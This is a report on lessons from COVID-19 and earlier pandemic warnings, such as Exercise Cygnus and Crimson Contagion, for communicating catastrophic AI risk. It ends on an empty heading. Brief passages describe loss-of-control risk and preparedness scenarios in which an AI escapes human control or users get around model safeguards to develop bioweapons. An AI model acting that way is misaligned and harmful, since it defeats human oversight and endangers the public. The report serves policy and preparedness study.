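# Lessons from pandemic and COVID-19 risk communication for AI

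## The pandemic, and the terms needed to compare it with AI

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2. The first known patients fell ill in Wuhan, China, in December 2019, and the virus spread to every country. By the time the World Health Organization (WHO) ended its global emergency in May 2023, it had received reports of almost seven million deaths. Its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, put the real toll at 20 million or more (WHO, 2023).

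People who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe often point to the COVID-19 pandemic. Experts had predicted something like it for years, many officials played it down in its first weeks, and messages about masks and lockdowns then divided the public. Whether any of this applies to AI depends on who said what, when, and on what evidence.

### From Wuhan to the end of the emergency

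A few organizations and people recur throughout this report. WHO is the United Nations' health agency. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is the US federal agency that tracks disease and issues health advice. Anthony Fauci, whom many Americans saw as the face of the response, directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a federal research institute. In Britain, the main actors are the UK government, the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the scientists who advised them, above all the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty.

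On 31 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission reported a cluster of pneumonia cases, according to WHO's (2020) chronology. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January 2020, and the United States confirmed its first a week later, according to the CDC's museum timeline. WHO's Emergency Committee, a panel of independent experts, met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency. It met again on 30 January, and WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency on its advice. WHO then knew of 7,818 confirmed cases, only 82 of them outside China. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, confirmed the country's first two patients on 31 January, according to *UK's Covid timeline* in The Week.

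On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, who was managing CDC's response, told Americans to expect disruption that might be severe. On 11 March, with more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries, WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic. The Trump administration declared a national emergency two days later. On 16 March the UK government advised people to keep their distance from others, and on 23 March it ordered a lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), concluded that the response of the four British governments was often "too little, too late".

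WHO raised its formal alarm, the highest that international law provides, almost six weeks before 11 March, the day many people remember it doing so. On 11 March it described COVID-19 as a pandemic, a term for how far a disease has spread. Gavi's *COVID-19 is no longer a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* explains that WHO does not officially declare that a pandemic has begun or ended. Even specialists missed the difference. At the press conference in May 2023, Helen Branswell, a reporter for the health news site STAT, said she had taken the March statement for a declaration, and WHO's own technical lead, Maria Van Kerkhove, spoke of declaring the pandemic over and had to correct herself. CDC's museum timeline still describes WHO as "declaring" a pandemic on 11 March.

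In early April 2020 CDC began recommending masks for everyone outside the home. US regulators authorized the first vaccine on 11 December, and three days later the recorded American death toll passed 300,000. The last British restrictions ended in May 2022, which is where Hallett, the chair of the UK inquiry, ends her account in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*. Healio reported in *WHO says COVID-19 no longer a global public health emergency* (2023) that Tedros ended the global emergency on 5 May 2023, 1,221 days after WHO first learned of the Wuhan cluster, and that the US government planned to end its own on 11 May. By then the public had been receiving official advice, and changes to it, for more than three years.

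### Risk, and communicating it

Risk communication means telling people about a danger so that they can judge it and act on it. CDC's emergency manual, *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication* (*CERC*, 2018), defines it similarly and distinguishes it from crisis communication by purpose. A crisis communicator speaks for the organization in trouble and wants to explain and persuade, while a risk communicator is an outside expert who has time to spare and wants to help people decide for themselves. In an epidemic, one person has to do both jobs in a hurry while facing the same danger as the audience. Much of the later dispute over COVID-19 messages is about how much an agency may persuade while presenting itself as informing.

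Sandman (2024), in *Risk=Hazard+Outrage*, gives the traditional definition of risk as magnitude times probability, or how bad the outcome would be multiplied by how likely it is. A low-probability, high-impact risk is unlikely in any one year but would do very great harm if it happened. Suppose a disease has a 1% chance of breaking out in any given year and would kill ten million people if it did. Its expected toll is 0.01 × 10,000,000, or 100,000 deaths a year. An ordinary illness that reliably kills 100,000 people a year has the same expected toll, but the invented disease kills no one in most years, and in those years an official who spent money on it has nothing to show for the expense. Over 30 years, though, if each year's chance is independent of the rest, the probability of at least one outbreak is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

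Peter Sandman, an American risk-communication consultant, thinks the traditional definition of risk, magnitude times probability, leaves out half of the problem. He calls that product "hazard" and adds "outrage", which is everything about a danger that upsets people. He puts the correlation between how dangerous something is and how much it upsets people at about 0.2, which would explain 4% of the variation. He puts the correlation between how upset people are and how much danger they think they are in at about 0.7, which would explain roughly half. These are round figures from a lecture to public health students, best read as a practitioner's rule of thumb.

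The scheme is useful mainly because it gives the communicator a different job in each situation. When the hazard is high and people are calm, the job is to worry them, which Sandman calls precaution advocacy. When the hazard is low and people are upset, the job is to calm them. When the hazard is high and people are already upset, the job is to help them bear it and choose sensible precautions. Warning about a virus that has barely left China, or about an AI system that nobody has built yet, is precaution advocacy. The scheme's weakness, which Sandman concedes, is that it depends entirely on judging the hazard correctly, and a company and its critics may each be trying, in good faith, to move the public in opposite directions.

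Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI systems cause harm on the scale of a pandemic or worse, up to human extinction. One feared route is misuse, such as someone building a biological weapon with an AI system's help. Another is loss of control, in which systems more capable than people pursue goals that their makers did not intend and cannot correct. Many of the warnings come from inside the field. In May 2023, the month WHO ended its COVID-19 emergency, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind modern neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Other researchers consider such fears far-fetched, or a distraction from harms that AI already causes.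 Some of those who warn of a catastrophe would reject the label "low-probability" because they think one is likely, and in 2026 some of them expect it within a few years.

### Three things to trust in a speaker

Few listeners can check a warning about a new virus or a future AI system, so most have to decide whether to trust the person giving it. They may trust that person's competence, honesty or good will without trusting all three. Competence is knowing the subject, honesty is saying what one believes, and good will is wanting what is good for the listener. An epidemiologist with a poor model can be honest and well-meaning and still be wrong. A doctor who exaggerates a danger so that patients will take care is competent and means well, but is not being honest with them.

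Sandman believes that American public health agencies spent decades in that doctor's position. They slanted their messages in ways that he grants saved lives. When he warned them that this would one day lose them the public's trust, they answered that it never had. He thinks it finally did during COVID-19. Sandman made his living urging such agencies to be candid, so he is not neutral, and how much of the later loss of trust his explanation covers is a separate question. But his account shows why good will and honesty need separate terms, since the agencies he describes were dishonest out of good will.

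CDC's *Basic tenets of emergency risk communication*, a two-page checklist for spokespeople, lists empathy, expertise, dedication and follow-through as what builds trust. Expertise is competence, and empathy is at least a sign of good will. Honesty is not on that list, though CDC tells spokespeople elsewhere in the checklist that candour protects their credibility.

The kind of trust a speaker loses matters. A failed forecast damages a reputation for competence, and better forecasts can repair it. If listeners find out that a speaker picked words for their effect, they have reason to doubt everything that speaker told them before. People who warn about AI may have the most trouble convincing listeners of their good will. Hardly anyone doubts that the head of an AI company understands the technology, but it is natural to wonder why someone would sell a product they call a threat to humanity.

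### What the guidance already said before 2020

When COVID-19 appeared, officials already had guidance they could use for a new disease in CDC's manual, which the agency had updated in 2018. The manual sets out six principles: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action, and show respect. Being first matters because people often go on preferring the source they heard first. CDC explains being credible as never compromising honesty in a crisis. Promoting action calms people by giving them something useful to do. Being first can conflict with being right, because early information about a new disease is often wrong. To reconcile the two, CDC says that being right can include stating what is not known and what is being done to find out.

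*Crisis Communication* (Sandman and Lanard, 2004) is more specific. Jody Lanard is a physician who has advised WHO on outbreaks, and she and Sandman wrote 25 recommendations to go with a training video. They tell officials to stress what they do not know, and to add that some of what they think they know may turn out to be wrong. Officials should also warn people to expect errors. This is forewarning, which means telling people ahead of time that advice will probably change, and why. When the advice does change, they say, officials should point out that it differs from the old advice, because presenting it as if it had always been the advice causes confusion and suspicion. Their example was a new disease, for which the recommended precautions were "bound" to change. They also rule out half-truths, because they believe a misleading half-truth can do as much damage as a lie.

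One of their recommendations is harder to apply to AI. If officials must get a risk wrong, Sandman and Lanard want them to err on the alarming side, because it is easier to say later that things are "better than we feared" than "worse than we thought". That works when events soon show how serious the risk is. Someone who warns for ten years about a danger that has not arrived gets no such chance to revise the warning downwards, and Sandman himself now talks of warning fatigue and of saving alarms for times when people are listening.

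The guidance also differed on whether officials should speak with one voice. CDC puts mixed messages from multiple experts first among its five pitfalls, and in its checklist it blames panic on mixed messages rather than on bad news. Sandman and Lanard want officials to let disagreement show and to speak with one voice only where everyone really agrees, though they admit that this is a minority view in their field. The Institute for Government (2021), a London think tank, gives CDC some support with its finding that inconsistent British government communication throughout 2020 had made it unclear what people were supposed to do. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a government can be consistent about the rule it wants people to follow today while being open that scientists disagree about the evidence for it.

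In May 2020, Sandman and Lanard (2020) complained in *Effective COVID-19 Crisis Communication* that officials, experts and journalists had often ignored this advice, but conceded in the same passage that hard evidence does not support all of it. Much of it is based on professional experience. The CDC manual is not an independent check on them, because Sandman was a consultant on it. When Lanard drafted outbreak guidelines for WHO in 2005, member states accepted five of her six core recommendations and rejected the sixth, "admit and apologize for errors". It is fair to say that officials who hid their doubts or changed course without saying so in 2020 went against advice they already had, but this does not show that the advice would have worked.

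### What a survey experiment can and cannot show

Researchers have since tested parts of the advice, mostly with survey experiments, which can isolate a cause better than polls or historical comparisons usually can. These experiments show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. For example, one group might read a confident statement about a vaccine, while another reads the same statement plus a sentence saying that the evidence may change. Both groups then rate how far they trust the speaker and say whether they would take the vaccine. Because people are assigned at random, the groups should be similar in age, politics and prior trust, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the added sentence caused the difference.

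However, the researchers measure stated trust and stated intention, usually within minutes of a single reading. People who say they would take a vaccine do not always get it. Participants also read the message without hearing the rival politicians, news hosts and relatives who would normally argue with it. Nor can an experimenter who stages a reversal of advice on one screen reproduce two years in which the same agency changes its advice several times while the reader's children are out of school.

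In *Crisis Messaging Journeys*, Ammari (2025) collected 275,124 tweets to, from or about CDC between January 2020 and January 2022, and found users citing the agency's earlier statements as "receipts" against its current ones. Users who questioned whether institutions deserved trust tended to stay in the conversation longer than those who posted approval. Ammari also notes that CDC's framework has no explicit guidance for an emergency whose middle phase lasts for months. Unlike an experiment, the tweets cover two years of real reversals. But people who tweet at a health agency are not a representative sample of the public, and they were not randomly assigned to hear consistent or changing advice, so the tweets cannot show how much of the distrust the reversals caused.

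## Warnings before 2020 and why they changed little

Both the warnings and the guidance on how to warn people existed before 2020. Governments had commissioned some of the warnings, and senior officials had contributed to most of the others.

### The warnings

In October 2016 the British government spent three days rehearsing a flu pandemic. Exercise Cygnus opened in the seventh week of an imagined outbreak that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. More than 950 people took part, from ministries, the health service, local emergency planners and six prisons. The organizers concluded that British plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", according to *Module 1*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report (Hallett, 2024). They drew 22 detailed lessons. One concerned how much help hospitals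 would need from social care, which had little spare capacity, if they moved patients out to make room.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which would have led the federal response to a real pandemic, ran a longer series of rehearsals called Crimson Contagion between January and August 2019. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a scenario in which tourists catch a new bird flu in China and fly home with it. The first American case appears in Chicago, and forecasters expect 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

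For the last exercise, over four days in August, HHS brought in 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. The exercise showed that HHS had no way to assign tasks to other departments and no money available to pay for their help. It would immediately need more than $10 billion for vaccines and supplies. American manufacturers could not make enough N95 masks, needles or syringes, and imports would not fill the gap because every other country would be buying too. States did not know which channel to use to request federal help, and they closed schools at different times, which confused the participants.

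Two more warnings came that autumn. In September the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel that WHO and the World Bank had set up in 2018, published *A World at Risk*. It warned of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. The board's members included Fauci and George Gao, the head of China's disease-control agency. On 18 October the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held Event 201, a tabletop exercise in New York about a fictional coronavirus that spread from pigs in Brazil and killed 65 million people in 18 months. A coronavirus was an obvious choice because two had already caused deadly outbreaks: SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) in 2002–03 and MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome) from 2012. Conspiracy theorists took the exercise's resemblance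 to COVID-19 as proof of a plot, and in January 2020 the Johns Hopkins center had to explain that it had not made a prediction.

The more detailed warnings were also less public. HHS restricted its Crimson Contagion report to people with a need to know, and released it in September 2020, four months after a freedom-of-information request. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, saw the Cygnus report only because another body went to court in 2020. Cygnus and Crimson Contagion barely qualify as risk communication, because officials had mostly warned one another.

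The Global Health Security Index gave the public a more comforting picture. The Johns Hopkins center published it in October 2019 with the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Economist Intelligence Unit, scoring 195 countries out of 100 for their readiness. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The average was about 40, and the index's main conclusion was that no country was fully prepared. But the ranking was easier to remember, and President Trump held it up at a press conference in February 2020. Hallett found that in 2019 people in Britain and abroad widely believed the UK was among the best prepared countries in the world.

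### Planning for flu

To explain how Britain could rank so high and do so badly, Hallett starts with its risk assessments. Officials planned around "reasonable worst-case scenarios", and they had two for human infectious disease. The 2019 assessment put deaths at 820,000 in a flu pandemic and 200 from a new disease that was not flu.

Officials had based the smaller scenario on SARS, which did not spread easily enough to become a pandemic. Their expert committee had called such an outbreak probable but said it could not estimate the impact. The officials used the small number without that caveat. As a result, neither scenario covered a new virus that spread as widely as flu, and neither set of plans included measures for stopping one. Plans for SARS-like diseases included contact tracing and isolation, but only for a handful of patients. England's four specialist centres for dangerous airborne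 diseases had eight beds in total. Flu planners expected millions of patients, but assumed that nobody could stop the spread.

That assumption came from the government's only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011. Planners supposed that half the population would develop symptoms and that 2.5% of those people would die, which is 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. They aimed to "cope with" up to 315,000 of these deaths in the first 15 weeks. Hallett writes that when officials called Britain well prepared, they meant that it should be able to manage deaths on this scale, not that it could prevent them. Most people who heard that Britain was ready for a pandemic would have taken it to mean that the country could prevent them.

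Concentrating on flu was reasonable given what planners knew at the time. Experts throughout the West thought flu was the greatest pandemic threat, and Whitty told the inquiry that it still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency-planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, said that her staff lacked the capacity to plan for many different pandemics. Other witnesses called COVID-19 a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

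Hallett rejects that description, because after SARS and MERS a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable. Her argument is stronger. A planner in 2016 needed only to ask what would happen if something like SARS spread as easily as flu, not to predict COVID-19 itself. But Hallett wrote knowing which gap in planning the virus had exposed. An inquiry into another disaster would have found a different gap, and Hammond's point that a small office cannot close them all would still hold.

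### Recommendations that nobody owned

Officials also failed to do much of what they had agreed to do, which the wrong scenario does not explain. In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, they rehearsed a MERS outbreak in an exercise called Alice. The simulated outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its outbreak the year before and discussed quarantining people in hotels. They drew up 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The health department was supposed to assign these actions, but Hallett found that it never did. Nobody finished the briefing paper or the quarantine plan. The councils' association first heard of the exercise in 2022.

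Cygnus got more attention. At a ministerial committee in February 2017, the prime minister, Theresa May, noted that pandemic flu was the greatest risk the country faced. The committee asked for work on more radical ways to slow transmission and on whether non-essential workers should stay at home. But nobody raised the main finding of Cygnus, that the country could not cope, and the committee never met again. A new board took over the work but left the radical measures out of its plan, and it did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that he had found the board's existence "reassuring". By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

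Much of the delay in 2019 came from Operation Yellowhammer, the urgent planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic work. Two former ministers defended the operation, saying it gave the government about 15,000 extra people to redeploy and a better understanding of supply chains. Yellowhammer was not the original cause of the delay. Hammond had complained in August 2017 that the health department was putting too few resources into pandemic work, and Hallett concludes that the board would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer.

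The American record is harder to judge. HuffPost relayed a New York Times report that the Trump administration took little action on many of the lessons of Crimson Contagion. However, the covering letter on HHS's final report is dated 9 December 2019, about three weeks before Wuhan announced its first cluster. Even a determined government could not have built mask factories between the August exercise and the new year. HHS also lacked the authority and money to act, although it was officially responsible for the problem.

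### Recent outbreaks, bad and mild

South Korea and Taiwan did better in early 2020, and both had recently dealt with a serious outbreak. In 2015 a traveller brought MERS from the Middle East into South Korean hospitals, and the authorities quarantined about 17,000 people. Afterwards, Hallett reports, the country developed spare isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and in January 2020 it used them to find and isolate carriers. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS, could trace and quarantine contacts within days and restricted international travel early. Britain, by contrast, had recorded four cases of SARS and five of MERS.

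The accounts of both countries come mainly from a statement by Jeremy Hunt, who was British health secretary from 2012 to 2018 and so was responsible for much of what he criticized. Two countries are also thin evidence for a general rule. Toronto had a serious SARS outbreak in 2003, but Canada did not keep COVID-19 out in 2020 as Taiwan did. Money spent after a scare does not always fix the weak points, either. Congress provided $5.4 billion in emergency funding during the Ebola epidemic of 2014, and according to Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak a cascade of warnings went unheeded*, some of it helped fund the office that later ran Crimson Contagion. That money helped find the gaps, but most of them were still there in 2019.

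Britain had drawn the opposite lesson from its own recent pandemic. In June 2009 WHO declared swine flu, a new H1N1 strain, a pandemic. The next month England's chief medical officer published a worst case of 65,000 British deaths. The official count ended at 457, and much of the stockpiled vaccine and protective equipment went unused. A 2010 government review recorded unease that people could take worst-case figures for predictions.

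In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO and national governments of exaggerating the danger of the H1N1 flu and wasting public money. Critics pointed out that some of WHO's flu advisers had taken payments from drug companies. An independent committee under Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of malfeasance, but it criticized WHO for having no consistent way to describe a pandemic's severity. WHO had used "pandemic" only to describe how widely the disease had spread, but the public took it as a statement about how many people would die.

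WHO was right about the spread in 2009. Researchers later estimated that about 284,000 people died worldwide, compared with 18,449 in the official count. A strong response was sensible when the virus was new and its severity unknown, but it later looked like a false alarm. This complicates Sandman and Lanard's advice to err on the alarming side, because officials were able to deliver the good news within months and critics still accused them of scaremongering.

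Swine flu's effect on planners may have mattered more than its effect on the public. Hallett thinks it gave the British governments a false sense of security. The 2010 review called the response "proportionate and effective", but also warned that a more severe pandemic would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. Seven years after the outbreak, participants in Cygnus relied on their memories of 2009 instead of consulting the plans.

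### Why a correct warning usually looks wrong

Suppose the chance of a catastrophic pandemic is 2% each year, independent of other years. The chance of a decade without one is then 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Someone who states this risk correctly and spends ten years urging governments to prepare will therefore look wrong at the end more than four times out of five. The chance of having seen a catastrophic pandemic reaches one half only after a full career of about 34 years.

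The 2% is a round but plausible number. Hallett's table of past outbreaks includes seven respiratory pandemics between 1889 and 2019. Two of them, the flu of 1918 and COVID-19, killed more than 20 million people. Two in 131 years is about 1.5% a year, though with so few events the true rate could easily be half or double that.

Ten years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence against someone who warned that the yearly chance of one was 2%. Such a decade is 82% likely if the warner is right, and 98% likely if a sceptic who puts the yearly chance at 0.2% is right. A listener who began by giving them even odds should still give the warner about 45% afterwards. The decade isn't evidence that the warner's estimate was well founded either, since someone who had made up the 2% figure would have seen the same ten years.

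How far this excuses people who warn about AI depends on what they forecast. Someone who puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% can use the same defence, although there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check the figure against. The defence fails if the forecast is 20% a year, because the probability of ten years without a catastrophe would then be only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and such a decade should make listeners doubt the forecast. Forecasts of a catastrophe within a few years can be tested, so people who make them should say in advance what they would conclude if it did not happen.

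### What AI planners have borrowed

A few researchers have begun to ask how governments should prepare for an AI emergency, using pandemics as both a model and a cautionary tale. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how well the US government could handle three cases: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign actor who steals a powerful model, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. It recommended regular drills, formal plans with agreed triggers, a dedicated emergency unit, and a clearer division of responsibility between agencies. It also noted that the government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risk. Much of this resembles the lessons of Cygnus. Crimson Contagion suggests that agencies also need the ability to carry out their responsibilities, because HHS already had a clear responsibility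 and could not act on it.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) start *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* with the British mistake with flu. They blame the failure on planners who did not foresee that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. That explanation is probably too narrow, because Hallett's table lists symptomless infection as widespread in earlier flu pandemics too, and she puts more weight on the belief that nobody could halt the spread. But their larger point matches hers. The British security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and anything below a 1-in-100,000 likelihood, and it treats AI as a long-running trend rather than a possible emergency. It could therefore miss an AI crisis much as it missed COVID-19.

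They propose asking what a government would need to be able to do across many different dangers, instead of ranking those dangers by likelihood. They consider four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each kind they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, which gives eight scenarios. They then ask whether a given capability would help in each scenario, whether the government could deploy it in time, and whether anything else could replace it.

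In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues judged that existing institutions could absorb part of a biological or cyber crisis, and that preparation was weakest for loss of control and concentration of power. Mobilizing government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. These results are tentative, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. The pilot covered 13 of 65 capabilities, and the research team produced the ratings itself, with at most two per capability. The pilot shows that a small team can do the exercise, but it provides very little evidence about how ready any government is.

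Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that AI companies' safety policies cover preventing harm at length, by testing models and withholding dangerous ones, but include little about who would do what if prevention failed. His explanation is that everyone shares the benefit of preparing while a few organizations bear the cost, which would also explain why the Cygnus lessons changed little. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would trigger a response and what they would do. A public authority could then look for gaps before a crisis. He also recognizes the problem seen with swine flu, that triggers which go off too easily damage their owners' credibility and create pressure to loosen the standards.

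One of Mengesha's models is the International Health Regulations, the treaty that obliges countries to report outbreaks to WHO quickly so that everyone learns of a danger at the same time. He suggests that this kind of openness could improve coordination a good deal even without legal commitments. The treaty's history gives some reason to doubt this, since WHO used it to declare an emergency in January 2020 but most governments waited until March to act.

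## Official reassurance in the first weeks of 2020

WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, and for most of the next six weeks American leaders told the public that the risk was low. Much of what they said was true at the time. But many listeners, encouraged by some officials, took a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety and treated statements about the current risk as forecasts.

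### "No clear evidence"

WHO's *Novel Coronavirus* (2020), a notice dated 12 January, reported that no health workers in Wuhan had caught the new virus and that there was "no clear evidence of human to human transmission". WHO said it was "reassured" by the quality of China's investigation. Two days later, according to Sixth Tone, Maria Van Kerkhove, then acting head of WHO's emerging-diseases unit, told Reuters that the virus might be spreading within families, but that it was "very clear" that there was no sustained transmission. One of the 41 known patients was the wife of a market worker and had apparently never visited the market. The same day, WHO tweeted that the Chinese authorities had found no clear evidence of transmission between people. Business Insider relayed a report that the tweet came from people inside WHO who were uneasy about Van Kerkhove's warning.

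"No clear evidence" can mean that investigators have looked hard and found nothing, or that they have barely started looking. Journalists tended to take it to mean the first. A reporter wrote in Science News' *What we know — and don’t know — about a new virus* that the lack of evidence made an epidemic "less likely". Two months later, Givas (2020) quoted the tweet correctly in *WHO haunted by January tweet saying China found no human transmission*, but the headline left out the words "clear evidence".

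The more likely a search is to detect human-to-human spread, the more reassuring it is when it finds none. Suppose an official initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the virus spreads between people. If investigators with a few dozen patients would miss such spread 80% of the time, finding none lowers the probability only to about 44%. If they would miss it 10% of the time, the probability falls to about 9%. The search in mid-January was probably closer to the first case.

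The American search for cases in February was also weak. CDC's test kits had not worked properly, and it mainly tested people who had travelled to an affected area or been near a known patient. Someone who caught the virus from a stranger in the United States would not normally qualify for a test, so CDC was unlikely to find community spread (cases with no known source). A slide at an internal CDC meeting on 24 February included a warning that the country had probably missed some infected travellers, perhaps around New York. Two days later President Trump told reporters that the government was testing everybody it needed to and finding "very little problem". CBS News' *Trump taps Pence to head up coronavirus outbreak response* (2020) reports that, minutes after he finished, CDC announced that a Californian with no relevant travel or known contact had the virus.

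AI companies face the same difficulty when they report finding no evidence that a model can, for example, help someone build a weapon. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the test was to detect the ability if the model had it.

### Low risk now

At the same press conference Trump said that the risk to Americans "remains very low", according to the White House transcript (2020). Alex Azar, the health secretary, spoke more cautiously, calling the "immediate risk" low but adding that it could change quickly and that Americans should expect more cases. Trump predicted that the country's 15 cases would be "close to zero" within a couple of days. He was not counting another 45 people whom the government had brought home from Wuhan and from a cruise ship in Japan. A week later the vice-president put the number of American cases at more than 100, according to Rev's *Mike Pence & Coronavirus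 Task Force Update Transcript* (2020).

A small number of infections can be a poor guide to what follows. Suppose 100 people are infected and the total doubles every three days. After 15 days there are 3,200 infections, and after 30 days, or ten doublings, there are 102,400, half of them from the last three days. In a country of 330 million, an official who says on the first day that hardly anyone has the virus is right, since only one person in 3.3 million does, but a month later about one in 3,200 does.

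Deaths lag even further behind infections. If infections double every three days and people who die do so three weeks after infection, there are seven doublings in between, so there are 128 times as many infections on the day of a death as there were when that person was infected. The three-day doubling is only an illustration, and no epidemic keeps it up for long, because people change their behaviour and the virus runs out of people to infect. Wider testing also explains some of the rise in reported American cases, but an official who waits for a large number of cases or deaths before acting will always act late.

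Some people claimed in 2026 that AI is at its "February 2020", and their claim rests on this arithmetic. An AI system that does no harm today may well have a harmful successor. However, epidemics double because each patient infects several others, and nobody has found an equally simple rule for how harm from AI grows.

### "The flu is the real threat"

When Trump compared COVID-19 with influenza, he did not account for growth in cases, because he was comparing the first weeks of a new disease with a full year of an established one. On 26 February he told reporters he had been amazed to learn that flu kills between 25,000 and 69,000 Americans a year, and he contrasted that with 15 COVID-19 patients, most of whom were recovering.

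Journalists had been comparing the virus to flu for weeks. *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (Alexander, 2020) quotes a Daily Beast complaint that a virus with no American deaths was dominating the headlines while flu was "the real threat", and a Vox tweet that asked whether this would be a deadly pandemic and answered "No". Graham (2020), an essayist and technology investor, concluded that commentators dared to be so definite because they were used to making predictions too vague to fail or too distant for anyone to remember, and did not realize that an epidemic would prove them wrong within weeks. Many predictions about AI, both hopeful and gloomy, are still vague or distant.

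The flu comparison was also a poor guide to expected deaths. Suppose that in February someone thought there was only a 10% chance of a pandemic that would kill 500,000 Americans. The expected toll was then 50,000, about the same as in a bad flu season, and those deaths would be in addition to deaths from flu.

Some reporters did better with the same facts. On 6 February Kelsey Piper of Vox wrote that the virus had killed fewer people than flu in January but might kill more in February, and that it was too soon to tell people they had nothing to worry about.

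### Messonnier's briefing

Nancy Messonnier ran CDC's centre for respiratory diseases and was the agency's main spokesperson on the virus. On the morning of 25 February, she told reporters by telephone that the question was no longer so much whether community spread would happen in the United States as "exactly when". The country had 14 confirmed cases at the time, not counting people flown home.

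In the CDC (2020) transcript, she lists what might follow: closed schools, online lessons, remote work, cancelled gatherings and postponed surgery. She concedes that school closures are among the measures most likely to cause harm, including lost income. She then says she told her children over breakfast that they were not at risk right now, but that the family should prepare for "significant disruption of our lives". She also called the local school superintendent to ask about closure plans, and suggests that other parents do the same.

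Messonnier followed much of the advice that Sandman and Lanard had been giving since 2004. She gave people something to do and warned them that CDC's guidance was likely to change as the agency learned more. Asked how bad the outbreak would be, she said that it might be "reasonably mild" or "very severe" and that CDC did not know which. She hoped people would look back and feel over-prepared. Her one error was saying that there was "no spread in the community", and she later acknowledged that there had been cases CDC had not detected.

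Messonnier told the breakfast story deliberately. In the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Interview of Nancy Messonnier* (2021), she explained that CDC had spent weeks advising people to prepare without getting through to them, so she and her communications team decided to make the message personal. That afternoon Azar and CDC's deputy director, Anne Schuchat, held another briefing, which Messonnier thought covered much the same facts but did not convey the same urgency.

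Trump, returning from India, was furious about the stock market and blamed CDC, according to Salon's *Trump “furious” CDC issued coronavirus warnings that “spooked” stock market* (2020). The Dow fell almost 900 points that day. But it had fallen more than 1,000 the day before, when Messonnier had not yet spoken, so she can't have caused the whole slide. *Trump threatened to fire top CDC doctor for sounding pandemic alarm* (O'Connell, 2020) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the president wanted to dismiss her.

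The same day, Trump's economic adviser, Larry Kudlow, said on television that the United States had contained the virus "pretty close to airtight". Axios' *Kudlow defends claiming U.S. had coronavirus "contained" in February* (2020) reports that he defended this as a statement of the facts at the time. Messonnier's testimony partly supports him, since she recalled a general feeling at CDC that the virus was contained at that moment, but they differed about what would happen next. According to the Washington Examiner's *‘Close to airtight’*, Kudlow praised health officials for laying out emergency plans and added that the plans might never go into effect.

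Accounts also differ on whether the White House punished CDC for the briefing. Messonnier testified that Azar's call afterwards had upset her, but lawyers for the health department stopped her from repeating what he said. She also testified that nobody had told her to tone down her language. Before the briefing, the department had generally seen only her topics in advance, but afterwards it reviewed her scripts. CDC gave no telephone briefings of this kind between 9 March and 12 June. *Messonnier, Birx Detail Political Interference In Coronavirus Response* (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2021) attributes CDC's fewer media appearances to Trump's anger. Messonnier was more cautious, saying that the White House would normally take over public communication as an epidemic grew. Both explanations could be true. According to Gumbrecht and Small's *House committee releases new evidence from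 investigation into Trump administration interference*, Schuchat told the same investigation that many at CDC had felt "muzzled".

Many of the people best placed to warn about an AI system work for the company that sells it, and a frank warning could directly cost that company money.

### The case for the reassurers

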